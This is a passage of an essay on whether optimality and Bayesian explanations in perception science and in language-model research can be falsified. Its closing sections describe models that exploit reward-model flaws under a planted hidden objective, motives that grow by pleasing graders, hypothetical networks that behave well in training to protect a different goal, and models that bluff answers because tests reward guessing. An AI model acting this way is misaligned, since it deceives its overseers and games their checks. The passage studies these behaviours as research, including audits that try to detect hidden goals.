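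The two costs differ greatly for errors of this size. Körding and Wolpert's inverted Gaussian had a width of about 2 cm, so people who kept that cost would have treated a miss of 6 cm as almost as bad as one of 12 cm. Sensinger and colleagues needed a width of 17.3 cm to fit the new data. The other cost's exponent hardly changed, with a median of 1.69 compared with 1.67 before. Both costs fitted the new data about equally well when their parameters were free to vary, so only the comparison between tasks distinguished them.

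A defender of the inverted Gaussian could propose that people widen it in proportion to their usual errors. An experimenter could test this new hypothesis by making one person's control gradually noisier. The exponent is also in doubt, because Cashaback and colleagues found values close to 2 and cite other studies that did too. They suggest that the cost function may depend on the task. Unless someone can predict which tasks have which exponent, such a cost function is as hard to refute as a lens formula with a different constant for each insect.

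### Combining what people learned apart

A person can behave almost optimally without calculating anything like the optimum. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, therefore called a comparison with ideal performance a necessary but weak test. Someone who practices with feedback for long enough could learn the best response to each situation by rote. Maloney and Mamassian proposed testing transfer instead. If people represent the prior, the sensory evidence and the loss function separately, they should be able to combine a familiar prior with a new kind of evidence immediately, whereas a rote learner would need more practice.

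In one such experiment, Yoshiyuki Sato and Konrad Kording taught people how reliable each kind of evidence was while using one prior, then changed the prior. When they reintroduced a kind of evidence that people had not yet seen with the new prior, people immediately weighted it differently, without feedback.

A harder version gave weaker results. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) had people locate a hidden octopus from a cloud of eight dots scattered around its position. A white octopus and a black one lived in different parts of the screen, and one roamed more widely than the other. After 900 trials with two kinds of cloud, the experimenters introduced a third, with dots spread twice as widely as in the looser of the first two. For the wider-roaming octopus, an ideal observer would reduce the weight on the dots from 85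 to 58 percent and rely more on where that octopus usually was.

The 26 participants did not give the new cloud significantly less weight than the familiar loose one. Twelve others, who had heard beforehand that one octopus "moves quite a bit", did reduce the weight significantly but still trusted the dots far too much. The results don't fit rote learning well either. A rote learner should have approached the right weight with practice, but the weight on the new cloud did not change significantly in either group over the remaining trials.

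The usual defense of the Bayesian account would be that these people had learned a slightly wrong prior but combined it correctly with the dots. *Are we really Bayesian?* (Lin, Do and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure that allows for this. Participants guessed where a coin had fallen into a pond, using the splashes and their experience of the thrower's accuracy. The experimenters estimated from each person's earlier guesses how reliable that person took the thrower and the splashes to be. They then calculated how much the person should change the weight on the splashes when a new combination of thrower and splashes appeared. The person's score was the actual change divided by the calculated change, so someone who should have lowered the weight from 0.8 to 0.5 but stopped at 0.65 would score 0.5.

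A perfect Bayesian scores 1 on this measure and a pure rote learner scores 0. People who had learned about two throwers one after the other averaged 0.59, and people who had learned about both together averaged 0.46, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall, the scores were clearly above 0 and below 1, and the pattern held in a second set of participants. In another experiment, people did better when the spread of the splashes was between two they had practiced with than when it was wider than any they had seen, though they fell short of the ideal in both cases. Lin and colleagues conclude that people can behave in a Bayesian way without doing the full Bayesian calculation. The score uses each person's own estimates, so a wrong prior can't explain the shortfall unless the method mismeasured what people believed.

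Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, want to build such tests into the definition of a probabilistic representation. They accept the critic's point that almost any behavior can be described by some probabilistic model. Under their definition, a brain's representation of uncertainty about a car's speed is probabilistic only if it is the same whether fog or darkness caused the uncertainty, and if it helps the animal learn new tasks efficiently. A brain could fail either requirement, whatever prior a theorist attributes to it.

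### The limits of a fly's vision

The standard of comparison for H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly, comes from physics. Bialek describes experiments in which a pattern jumped sideways by either 0.12 or 0.24 degrees. Using only the time between two of the neuron's spikes, an observer could correctly identify the jump about 75 percent of the time. The two jumps differ by about a tenth of the angle between neighboring light receptors in the fly's eye.

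A rough count of photons shows that this precision is possible. In 10 milliseconds each receptor catches about 100 photons, and because photons arrive at random, this number varies by about 10 percent. The light and dark parts of the pattern also differed by about 10 percent. A single receptor could therefore detect a movement only if it was about as large as the blur of the lens, a little over one degree. But H1 combines signals from about 1,000 receptors, and averaging them reduces the smallest detectable movement by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. That gives roughly 0.04 degrees, a third of the smallest movement the neuron detected. The factor of two mentioned earlier comes from a fuller calculation that uses the receptors' measured noise.

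Researchers measured the blur, the number of photons and the receptor noise in the optics and the receptors, so nobody could adjust them to suit H1. H1 could have turned out 20 times worse than the limit. It is less clear how close to the limit H1 had to come to count as optimal, since a factor of two is large by the standards of Parker's dung flies but small compared with a factor of 20.

Physics also helps determine how the fly should estimate speed. When a pattern slides past, its true speed is the change in brightness over time divided by the change across space. Noisy measurements can cause large errors in this ratio. If the change over time is 2 and the change across space is 0.2, the speed is 10, but an error of 0.1 in the change across space gives either 6.7 or 20. In noisy conditions, the beetles' rule of multiplying the two changes gives a better estimate, although it is systematically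 wrong.

So either rule can be optimal, depending on the noise and on what the fly usually sees. Clark and Fitzgerald (2024) make the same point in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*. They also report that no single optimization theory dominates research on motion vision, because investigators adapt the demands and constraints to each animal. The camera recordings from the woods left theorists much less free to choose conditions that suited the multiplication rule.

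The beetle experiments came before the theory, so the theory explained a known rule rather than predicting it. But the recordings also imply behavior that the beetle experiments did not show. In dimmer light, for example, the fly should average over longer times and multiply over a wider range of conditions, and Bialek reports that the neurons do both. For sharp enough edges, the best estimate should move toward division. He says the full comparison with the neurons' responses is still to be done.

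Clark and Fitzgerald discuss a further prediction from the statistics of natural scenes, which contain a few very bright points and many slightly dark ones. To exploit this asymmetry, a detector must compare light from at least three points at a time. People, monkeys, fish and flies all treat certain three-point patterns as motion. The effect was known in people before theorists explained it this way, but the tests on flies came afterward.

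### Textures and mosaics

Gašper Tkačik and his colleagues made a similar argument about visual textures in 2010. They turned photographs of natural scenes into grids of black and white squares and looked for patterns among neighboring squares that simpler patterns did not already imply. They found such patterns in some arrangements of four squares and almost none in others. People easily see textures built from the first kind of arrangement and hardly notice textures built from the second. Psychologists had already identified the visible textures, so this too explained known results, although the measurements from the photographs did not depend on the psychologists' data.

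In 2014, Ann Hermundstad, Tkačik and their colleagues extended the comparison to dozens of measurements of human sensitivity. They predicted that people should be most sensitive to the patterns that vary most from one natural scene to another. But efficient coding can also imply the opposite. A good code compresses whatever varies most when the main difficulty is sending signals through a channel with limited capacity, as in the optic nerve, and devotes more resources to whatever varies most when the main difficulty is having too few samples of the scene. Hermundstad and her colleagues argued that the visual cortex faces the second difficulty. Their argument is reasonable, but a theorist free to choose between the two after seeing the data could have explained either result.

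In 2021, Riccardo Caramellino and his colleagues tested a prediction that was already fixed. They trained rats to distinguish textures from random patterns. The theory and the human results both implied that rats should be best at patterns involving two squares, worse at those involving four, and worst at those involving three. The rats' performance followed this order. If sensitivity had fallen steadily as patterns became more complex, the rats would have done better with three squares than with four.

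A prediction about the retina was risky because it went against earlier findings in cats. Some ganglion cells respond when light increases (ON cells) and others when it decreases (OFF cells), and the cells of each type cover the visual field like tiles in a mosaic. The centers of an ON mosaic could lie on top of those of the matching OFF mosaic, in the gaps between them, or in no particular relation to them. The studies of cell positions in cats had found no relation. In 2021, Suva Roy and his colleagues calculated that the retina would transmit the most information about natural scenes if the centers of one mosaic avoided those of the other. They then found this arrangement in recordings from rodents and primates between types that respond to similar features, while types that respond to different features had unrelated mosaics.

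Later that year, Na Young Jun, Greg Field and John Pearson, who had all worked on the first study, showed that the best arrangement depends on the noise and on the statistics of the images, and that under some conditions the centers should coincide. If the recordings had shown coinciding mosaics, a defender could have pointed to these conditions. An experimenter can prevent this excuse by measuring the noise of the cells first and then using the same calculation to predict the arrangement.

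### Eight kinds of failure

A list of successes can't show how often people fall short of an optimum. In 2018, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed the evidence that people make suboptimal perceptual decisions and sorted these decisions into eight classes. For example, people set poor thresholds for reporting a signal, trade speed against accuracy badly, misjudge how confident they should be, and give the wrong weights to information from different senses.

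The thresholds are a clear example because the best one depends on the prior and the costs, as it did for the observer of the faint light, and the experimenter can fix both. Observers typically move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. People also fell short of the optimum in a version of the pointing task. In 2006, Shih-Wei Wu and the three investigators who had first used the task found that people did not choose the best aim points when the rewards and penalties were arranged less symmetrically.

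Rahnev and Denison argued that asking whether behavior is optimal had become unproductive, partly because researchers define "optimal" in different ways. They did not conclude that people are generally bad at perceiving things. They wanted models that specify what an observer assumes about the evidence, the prior and the costs, and how the observer decides. These models should explain both good and bad performance across many tasks. Tauber and his colleagues similarly proposed using Bayesian models as descriptions.

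Their article appeared with replies from many other researchers. Alan Stocker agreed that sorting behavior into optimal and suboptimal was of little use, but he wanted to keep the assumption of optimality because it had led researchers to their best models. He suggested that when behavior falls short of optimal, they should add constraints that describe the brain's limited capacity to process information.

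Observers in these experiments missed an optimum that the experimenter had fixed in advance, so the claim that they reach it was falsifiable, and for these tasks it is false. A critic who cites Rahnev and Denison's list can't also maintain that no result could have counted against optimality. But Stocker's remedy allows a defender to turn each failure into a success by adding a limit on processing. That limit is only a repair unless there is independent evidence for it, for example from measuring how many items a person can keep in mind and then predicting that person's threshold. Lippl and colleagues add that an inference with a wrong prior is still probabilistic, just as a statistician who starts from a mistaken model is still doing statistics.

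The list also doesn't show how common the failures are. Rahnev and Denison looked for suboptimal behavior, while many of the earlier papers were written to demonstrate optimality.

### Where the prior enters the brain

Recent work has moved from whether people use priors to where in the brain the prior takes effect. In 2025, Charles Findling and his colleagues in the International Brain Laboratory published recordings from across the brains of mice that had to report whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or the right. In some blocks of trials it appeared on the left 80 percent of the time, in others 20 percent. If the brain uses the prior only when making the decision, areas that handle the first stages of vision should carry no trace of it. The researchers found the mouse's estimate of the prior in at least 20 to 30 percent of brain regions, including the primary visual cortex and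 the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye. This counts against models in which only decision areas use the prior.

It leaves open what the visual neurons represent about the pattern. According to one theory, they represent only the likelihood (how well each possible stimulus explains the signals from the eye), and later areas add the prior. According to another, they already represent the posterior, which combines the two. Kuo and Walker (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*, report that no experiment has yet directly targeted this difference, and work out how to design one.

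In their design, an animal judges whether a striped pattern tilts left or right in two contexts with different priors. Suppose left tilts make up 80 percent of the patterns in context A and 20 percent in context B, and one pattern is so faint that it fits both tilts equally well. Neurons that represent the likelihood should respond to this pattern the same way in both contexts, while neurons that represent the posterior should respond differently, because the probability of a left tilt is still 80 percent in A and 20 percent in B.

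The experimenter trains one computer program to read the likelihood from the neurons and another to read the posterior, and compares their performance. If the neurons carry only the likelihood, the second program can't tell the contexts apart, so its best estimate for the faint pattern is 50 percent, and it loses 0.28 bits of information per trial. If the priors were 60 and 40 percent, the loss would be only 0.03 bits, and noise could easily hide it. Making the priors as different as possible doesn't work either, because if context A contained only left tilts and context B only right ones, the animal would hardly ever see the same pattern in both. Kuo and Walker calculate the priors that give the largest expected difference between the programs.

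The method was tested on simulated neurons. Existing recordings were also analyzed, but they could not distinguish the theories because the animals had experienced only one context. The new design specifies in advance which program should win under each theory. Supporters of the Bayesian brain could accept either result, so the experiment could count against either theory but not against the general idea that brains combine priors with evidence.

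## Explaining language models by their training objective

Researchers have to infer what a mouse or human brain is optimized for, but the developers of a language model know its objective because they wrote it and used it to train the model. An investigator can't replace that objective with another after seeing how the model behaves, so the critic's second premise seems not to apply. However, the investigator can still decide after seeing the behavior what should follow from the objective.

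Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word. (Strictly, they predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model receives the start of a passage and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "she posted the", for example, "letter" should get a high probability and "volcano" a low one. The training program then adjusts the model's connections so that the word that really came next would get a higher probability. The loss is the average, over all the training text, of

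−ln(probability given to the word that came next)

A word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Developers then train the model further on other scores, some from people who rate its answers and others from programs that check whether it solved a problem.

### What the record leaves open

Two models with the same objective will behave differently if one learns from recipes and the other from court judgments. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts the training text, the architecture and the objective as parts of the problem a model has to solve. The length of training matters too, since a network may adopt one strategy early and drop it later.

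Even networks with the same architecture and training text can reach almost the same loss and still behave differently. Suppose answers to a certain kind of puzzle make up one word in a million of the training text. One network gives the right answers a probability of 0.9, another gives them 0.01, and the two predict everything else equally well. Their average losses differ by only 0.0000045, so a low loss hardly shows whether a network can solve the puzzle. The loss also doesn't measure how a network handles text unlike its training text, or whether it has learned goals of its own.

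People can use a language model's training objective to explain both its successes and its failures. In one test, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, correctly counted 30 letters but gave the same answer when there were 29. Someone could explain the correct answer by saying that the model was trained to predict text, and that good predictions sometimes require counting. They could also explain the mistake by saying that the model was only trained to predict text and so can't count, and they could give either explanation without having predicted which letters it would miscount.

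### Probable and improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues said in advance which problems should be hard for language models. They compared their approach to adaptationism in biology and cited Gould and Lewontin's warning that such explanations can mislead. One of them, Thomas Griffiths, had defended Bayesian models of the mind against Bowers and Davis.

They began with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

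P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output fits the question, and the second measures how common the output is in text generally. If a task has only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for all other answers, so it shouldn't matter how common they are. But a model that has learned the task imperfectly will give some wrong answers a nonzero first factor, and it may output one of them because that answer is more common than the right one.

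Rot-13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Suppose a model is decoding the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and has reached the last word. Given what the model has learned of the cipher, the coded letters are 18 times as probable if the word is "owl" as if it is "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as common as "owl" in this position, the model will still give "own" about 56 times the probability of "owl".

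McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer was probable text, and better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They expected the probability of the input to have a weaker effect. To vary how probable the answers were, they took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled the words of the altered sentences. GPT-4 did much better when the answer was an original sentence than when it was a shuffled one. For acronyms, they compared common words with rare ones.

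| Task | GPT-4 accuracy, probable answers | GPT-4 accuracy, improbable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Form an acronym | 76% | 67% |

They also changed single words in ordinary sentences, as in the sentence about the owl. GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 both produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

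GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare tasks of similar difficulty. It decoded 82 percent of the sentences in which each letter had moved one place and 76 percent of those in which each had moved three, but only 2 percent when the letters had moved two places. A shift of two is no harder, but it is much rarer in Internet text. Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and writers on ciphers have followed him. Alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often in Internet text as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80 percent of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32 percent in reverse. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82 percent on ascending order and 80 percent on descending order.

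Any of these comparisons could have gone the other way, and McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions without fitting any parameters to the models' answers. One detail did not fit, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with rot-13, even though rot-13 was by far the most common shift in their sample of Internet text. They suggested that GPT-4's training text might differ from their sample, which may be true, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. A publicly known objective is of limited use for predicting details when the training text is secret.

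The results are also stronger evidence about the training text than about the objective. A network trained on the same text to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next word would presumably favor common answers and common tasks too.

A journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added three models (Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0) and reported the same kinds of effect.

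### Adding a second objective

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) saw reasons to expect either that the new training had removed the model's sensitivity to probability or that its earlier training on prediction had preserved it.

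The results were mixed. On rot-13, o1's accuracy was 92 percent for the most probable sentences and 47 percent for the least probable. But it did about equally well on common and rare tasks, and a gap appeared only when the tasks were harder, such as sorting words that all began with the letter i. Rare tasks could also take more reasoning even when accuracy hardly changed. o1 used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9 percent accuracy) than from the first letters (100 percent).

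McCoy and colleagues took both the improvement and the remaining sensitivity as support for explaining a model by all the objectives it was trained on. But they did not say how much weight each objective should have, so almost any amount of sensitivity, including none, would have fit the explanation. Only better performance on improbable answers than on probable ones would have clearly contradicted it. Someone with access to the model during training could make a riskier prediction by measuring how fast the sensitivity declined early in reasoning training and calculating how much should remain at the end.

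Current models no longer make many of the mistakes that the original experiments relied on. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters with 80.3 percent accuracy without reasoning and 99.3 percent with lengthy reasoning. Two of the six, both Claude models, made no mistakes in either condition. These scores don't show whether common answers are still easier than rare ones, and a model that makes no mistakes shows no difference in accuracy that could be used to test the theory.

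A result in *Rashid* (2026) suggests that models are still somewhat biased toward common text. When GPT-5.1 had to decipher texts whose original language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, it consistently guessed that the language was English. This result fits McCoy and colleagues' theory well, since English is so common on the Internet, but nobody had used the theory to predict it.

### Why models bluff

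In May 2025, someone asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Such confident falsehoods are called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain them by two objectives, one for the training on text and one for what follows.

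Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text, and that text always gives a date when a sentence calls for one. The model minimizes its expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates, so the dates it generates will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

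Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this by comparing the production of statements with the task of telling valid statements from errors. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They show that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test misclassified) − (number of valid statements)/(number of possible errors) − δ

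where δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces the statements it accepts and how often they occur in the training text. In the birthday example, each date has a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the test. With δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, which is almost exactly what it is.

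For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory gives a minimum error rate that an investigator can calculate before testing the model. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen only once is a standard estimate of how much remains unseen. A lower error rate would imply that the model was miscalibrated, and the investigator can measure calibration separately. Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns have since studied experimentally how the share of facts seen once, the error rate and miscalibration are related.

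Training on text rewards calibration, because a model that was systematically too confident could lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but they matched less well afterward. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* similarly reports that much of models' tendency to concentrate probability on a few options appears after instruction tuning (training to follow requests). Newer models, including the GPT-5 series, were "not obviously better".

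Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't do so reliably because developers want their models to do well on tests that reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

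They propose that each question should state a confidence target t and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target t of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. Answering would then lose 1 point on average if p is 0.8 and gain half a point if p is 0.95.

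The explanation therefore predicts that models optimized for such scores would abstain more often, and increasingly so as the target rose. An experimenter can check this by asking the same questions with different targets. Kalai and colleagues left open whether existing models would pass this test. If models kept bluffing after training with these scores, that would count against the explanation, unless the models had no usable signal of when they were likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have such a signal, at least for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

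The weakest step in this explanation is the one from the tests to the training. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy on most popular tests, but not how much developers' wish to do well on them changed any particular model. Developers know which scores they used and which versions they rejected, but outsiders have to infer this from the models' behavior, much as neuroscientists do with brains.

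A rival explanation is that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings may reward agreeable falsehoods. In that case a model's errors should lean toward what the user already believes, and an experimenter could test this by adding a mistaken hint to half the questions. Another argument starts from a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the correct output for every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a small database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. The proof also doesn't predict how often models err on birthdays, or whether a penalty for wrong answers would help.

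### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

When a prompt contains a few solved examples, a language model can often solve a similar problem, even though its weights stay the same. Many researchers explain this in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the examples update a prior that the model acquired in training. This raises the old worry that a theorist can find a prior to fit almost any behavior.

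Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoided it by testing something that has to hold for every prior, provided that the order of the examples doesn't matter. Suppose that a coin has landed heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and that an observer began by considering every bias equally likely. The observer should expect heads next with a probability of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 2/3. Another head would raise this to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The average of these, weighted by how likely each toss is, is

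2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3

So simulating the next toss can't change the prediction on average. This is called the martingale property. A system whose prediction moved to 0.8 after a simulated head and 0.6 after a simulated tail would violate it, because its average prediction would rise to 0.73. No prior about the coin's bias could justify raising the probability of heads on the basis of tosses the system generated itself.

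Falck and colleagues gave the results of 50 coin tosses to several language models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had them generate more tosses. Over 25 further tosses, most models behaved roughly as a Bayesian observer would, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 further tosses, the models departed from Bayesian behaviour more often. They did worse when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test written in words, about patients with a symptom and a disease.

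To allow for the models' errors, they concentrated on short runs and removed outliers, since a model with a 1 percent chance of going astray at each step will do so at least once in 63 percent of 100-step runs. They fitted no parameters to the models. They did need a prior to calculate how much chance variation to expect, but with this many tosses another reasonable prior would have made almost no difference.

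Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. A defender can still reply that the model is Bayesian but doesn't assume the order of the tosses is irrelevant. A language model gives a probability to every possible sequence of tosses, so its predictions are always consistent with some belief about sequences, such as that the coin changes as it is tossed. If that is enough to count as Bayesian, every language model is Bayesian, and the claim is as empty as a trivial objective. Falck and colleagues refuted the more interesting claim that these models treat the tosses as coming from one coin with an unknown bias.

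More recent models can also be sensitive to order when it should not matter. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) asked seven models which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. When they answered directly, they did poorly and relied mostly on the last few letters, but when they reasoned first, they gave nearly equal weight to every position. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found a similar contrast in a game where models had to identify a biased button. All eight setups it tested clearly improved as evidence accumulated when they used extended reasoning, but only one did when answering directly. Whether a model learns from a prompt like a Bayesian may therefore depend on whether it reasons first.

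### Memorizing and generalizing

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, judged the Bayesian account more favorably. They trained the small networks they studied, so they knew the training data as well as the objective. In one task, each sequence consists of balls drawn from one of many urns, and the network must predict the next ball.

Suppose there are only two urns, one with 90 percent red balls and the other with 20 percent, and that three of the first four balls drawn are red. A network that has memorized the urns should treat the first urn as much more likely and give the next ball an 84 percent probability of being red. A network that allows for any mixture of colors should put that probability at (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67 percent. Both predictions are Bayesian but come from different priors.

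Memorizing gives the lower loss on the training data, so the objective alone favors it. Yet networks trained on a moderate number of urns generalize at first and memorize later. Wurgaft and colleagues explained this as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. They write the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing as

γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

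Here N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much memorizing lowers the loss. K_M and K_G are the complexities of memorizing and generalizing, each estimated as the size of the smallest file achieved by compressing the code and data the strategy needs. Early in training the difference in complexity dominates, so the simpler strategy wins, but the advantage in loss counts for more as training continues. With more urns to remember, memorizing needs a larger file and takes over later.

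This formula has three free parameters, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the predictions of networks from 11 training runs, using only some of the combinations of training length and number of urns, and then checked the formula on the others as well. Across many variants of the urn task, the formula's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks'.

The formula also predicts when a network will switch from generalizing to memorizing. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term relative to the loss advantage would make the switch take four times as long. The networks' switching times did rise more than proportionally with the number of urns, although the last two switches came later than predicted. Raventós and colleagues had earlier claimed that with enough different tasks, a network only moves closer to generalizing as training goes on.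 The formula implies that it slowly drifts toward memorizing even then, and Wurgaft and colleagues observed this drift.

Raventós and colleagues had also called the generalizing strategy "non-Bayesian", because it isn't the best one for the tasks in the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues answer that this depends on the assumptions, and that generalizing can be optimal for a learner that prefers simple strategies. This looks like the familiar way of rescuing a theory by changing the prior, but it is less arbitrary than most cases because they measured complexity by file size rather than choosing it to suit each network. They also found that the formula worked well only with its assumptions about simplicity and the pace of learning. But its three parameters can take new values in each setting. One of them, β, fell in a regular way as networks got wider, so they could test the theory more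 severely by predicting β for a width they had not tried.

Falck and colleagues tested a property that every prior of the relevant kind implies, without fitting any parameters to their models. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three parameters and predicted behavior in detail. Their conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they studied different networks and meant different things by "Bayesian". Wurgaft and colleagues' formula fails the martingale test because the weights it gives to memorizing and generalizing are fixed by training and don't change as the network reads a prompt. In the example with two urns, equal weights give red a probability of 75.5 percent. If we use the formula to generate one more ball, its average prediction for the following ball is 74.9 percent. A full Bayesian would also use the balls in the prompt to judge whether they came from a familiar urn. Running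 Falck and colleagues' test on the small networks would show whether those networks do this or share the formula's slight inconsistency.

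## Explaining language models by goals they are said to pursue

Developers know which scores they used to train a language model, but not what outcomes, if any, the trained model steers toward. People who say that a model is trying to stay switched on, or to please whoever grades it, usually propose that goal after seeing the model's behavior. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore applies in full, and they can't answer it by pointing to the training record, because models with many different goals would have earned the same scores.

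In a simple example published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and his colleagues trained a program to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and running to the right had required the same moves throughout training, so nobody could have told from those moves which of the two the program had learned.

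Evan Hubinger and his colleagues had described the general problem in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They suggested that training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to bring about some outcome, and that this outcome might match the training objective only in situations that occur in training. In the case that worried them most, a network with a different goal scores well to keep training from changing that goal. If that is possible, good behavior in training is no evidence against a bad goal.

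### What selection leaves undecided

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to narrow the possibilities by treating training as a kind of natural selection. A "cognitive pattern", in their terms, is a computation inside the model that influences its actions. It could be as simple as a routine that makes a robot grab any piece of trash in the middle of its view, or as general as a desire to please. We should expect a trained model to have patterns whose resulting behavior leads training to strengthen them. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that this vocabulary could improve research on language models because it may correspond better to what happens in training.

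Suppose that at the start of reinforcement learning, a motive to help the user has three times as much influence on a model as a motive to please the grader, the process that scores its answers. If both motives always lead to the same answers, training strengthens them in the same proportion, and the ratio is still 3 to 1 at the end. But suppose the grader sometimes accepts answers that no user would want, so that the influence of the motive to please it grows by 1 percent per round relative to the other. After 200 rounds, its relative influence has grown by a factor of 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, and it has about 2.4 times as much influence as the motive to help the user.

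The starting ratio acts as a prior. Nobody knows its value for a real model, so a theorist can choose one that makes almost any motive win. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motives behind it. It also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives.

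To tell candidate goals apart, researchers have to put trained systems in situations where those goals call for different actions. Brown and Young (2026) did this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They compared agents trained on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, observing them in more than 250 environments outside their training. Studies of this size can show which goals a given training history tends to produce, which researchers can't learn from a single surprising agent.

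### A goal planted by the experimenters

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and his colleagues chose a language model's goal before looking for behavior that fit it. They trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They made up 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 through invented documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five.

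If the model had learned 47 separate habits, the remaining five flaws should not have affected its answers. If it aims at whatever reward models prefer, it should exploit any flaw it knows about. Both descriptions fit the 47 trained quirks equally well, but only the second predicted how the model behaved on the other five.

Marks and his colleagues also gave the model to four teams of investigators without saying what had been done to it. Three teams discovered the hidden goal. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internal activity or training data, did not. Because the organizers know the right answer, an exercise like this can show that a method of inferring goals fails. A method that succeeds might still miss goals that arose without anyone planting them, which may be less clearly defined and may lie deeper in the network.

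### Whose preferences the model follows

Nobody knows which goal an ordinary model pursues, but an experimenter can still set up a test in which two candidate goals predict different behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) does this for "reward-seeking", defined as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

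One way to test whether a model is seeking reward is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. The results are hard to interpret because models often suspect they are being tested. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. In another, a model thought the grader's stated preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. If investigators are free to assume what a model believes about its grader, they can therefore describe almost any action as reward-seeking.

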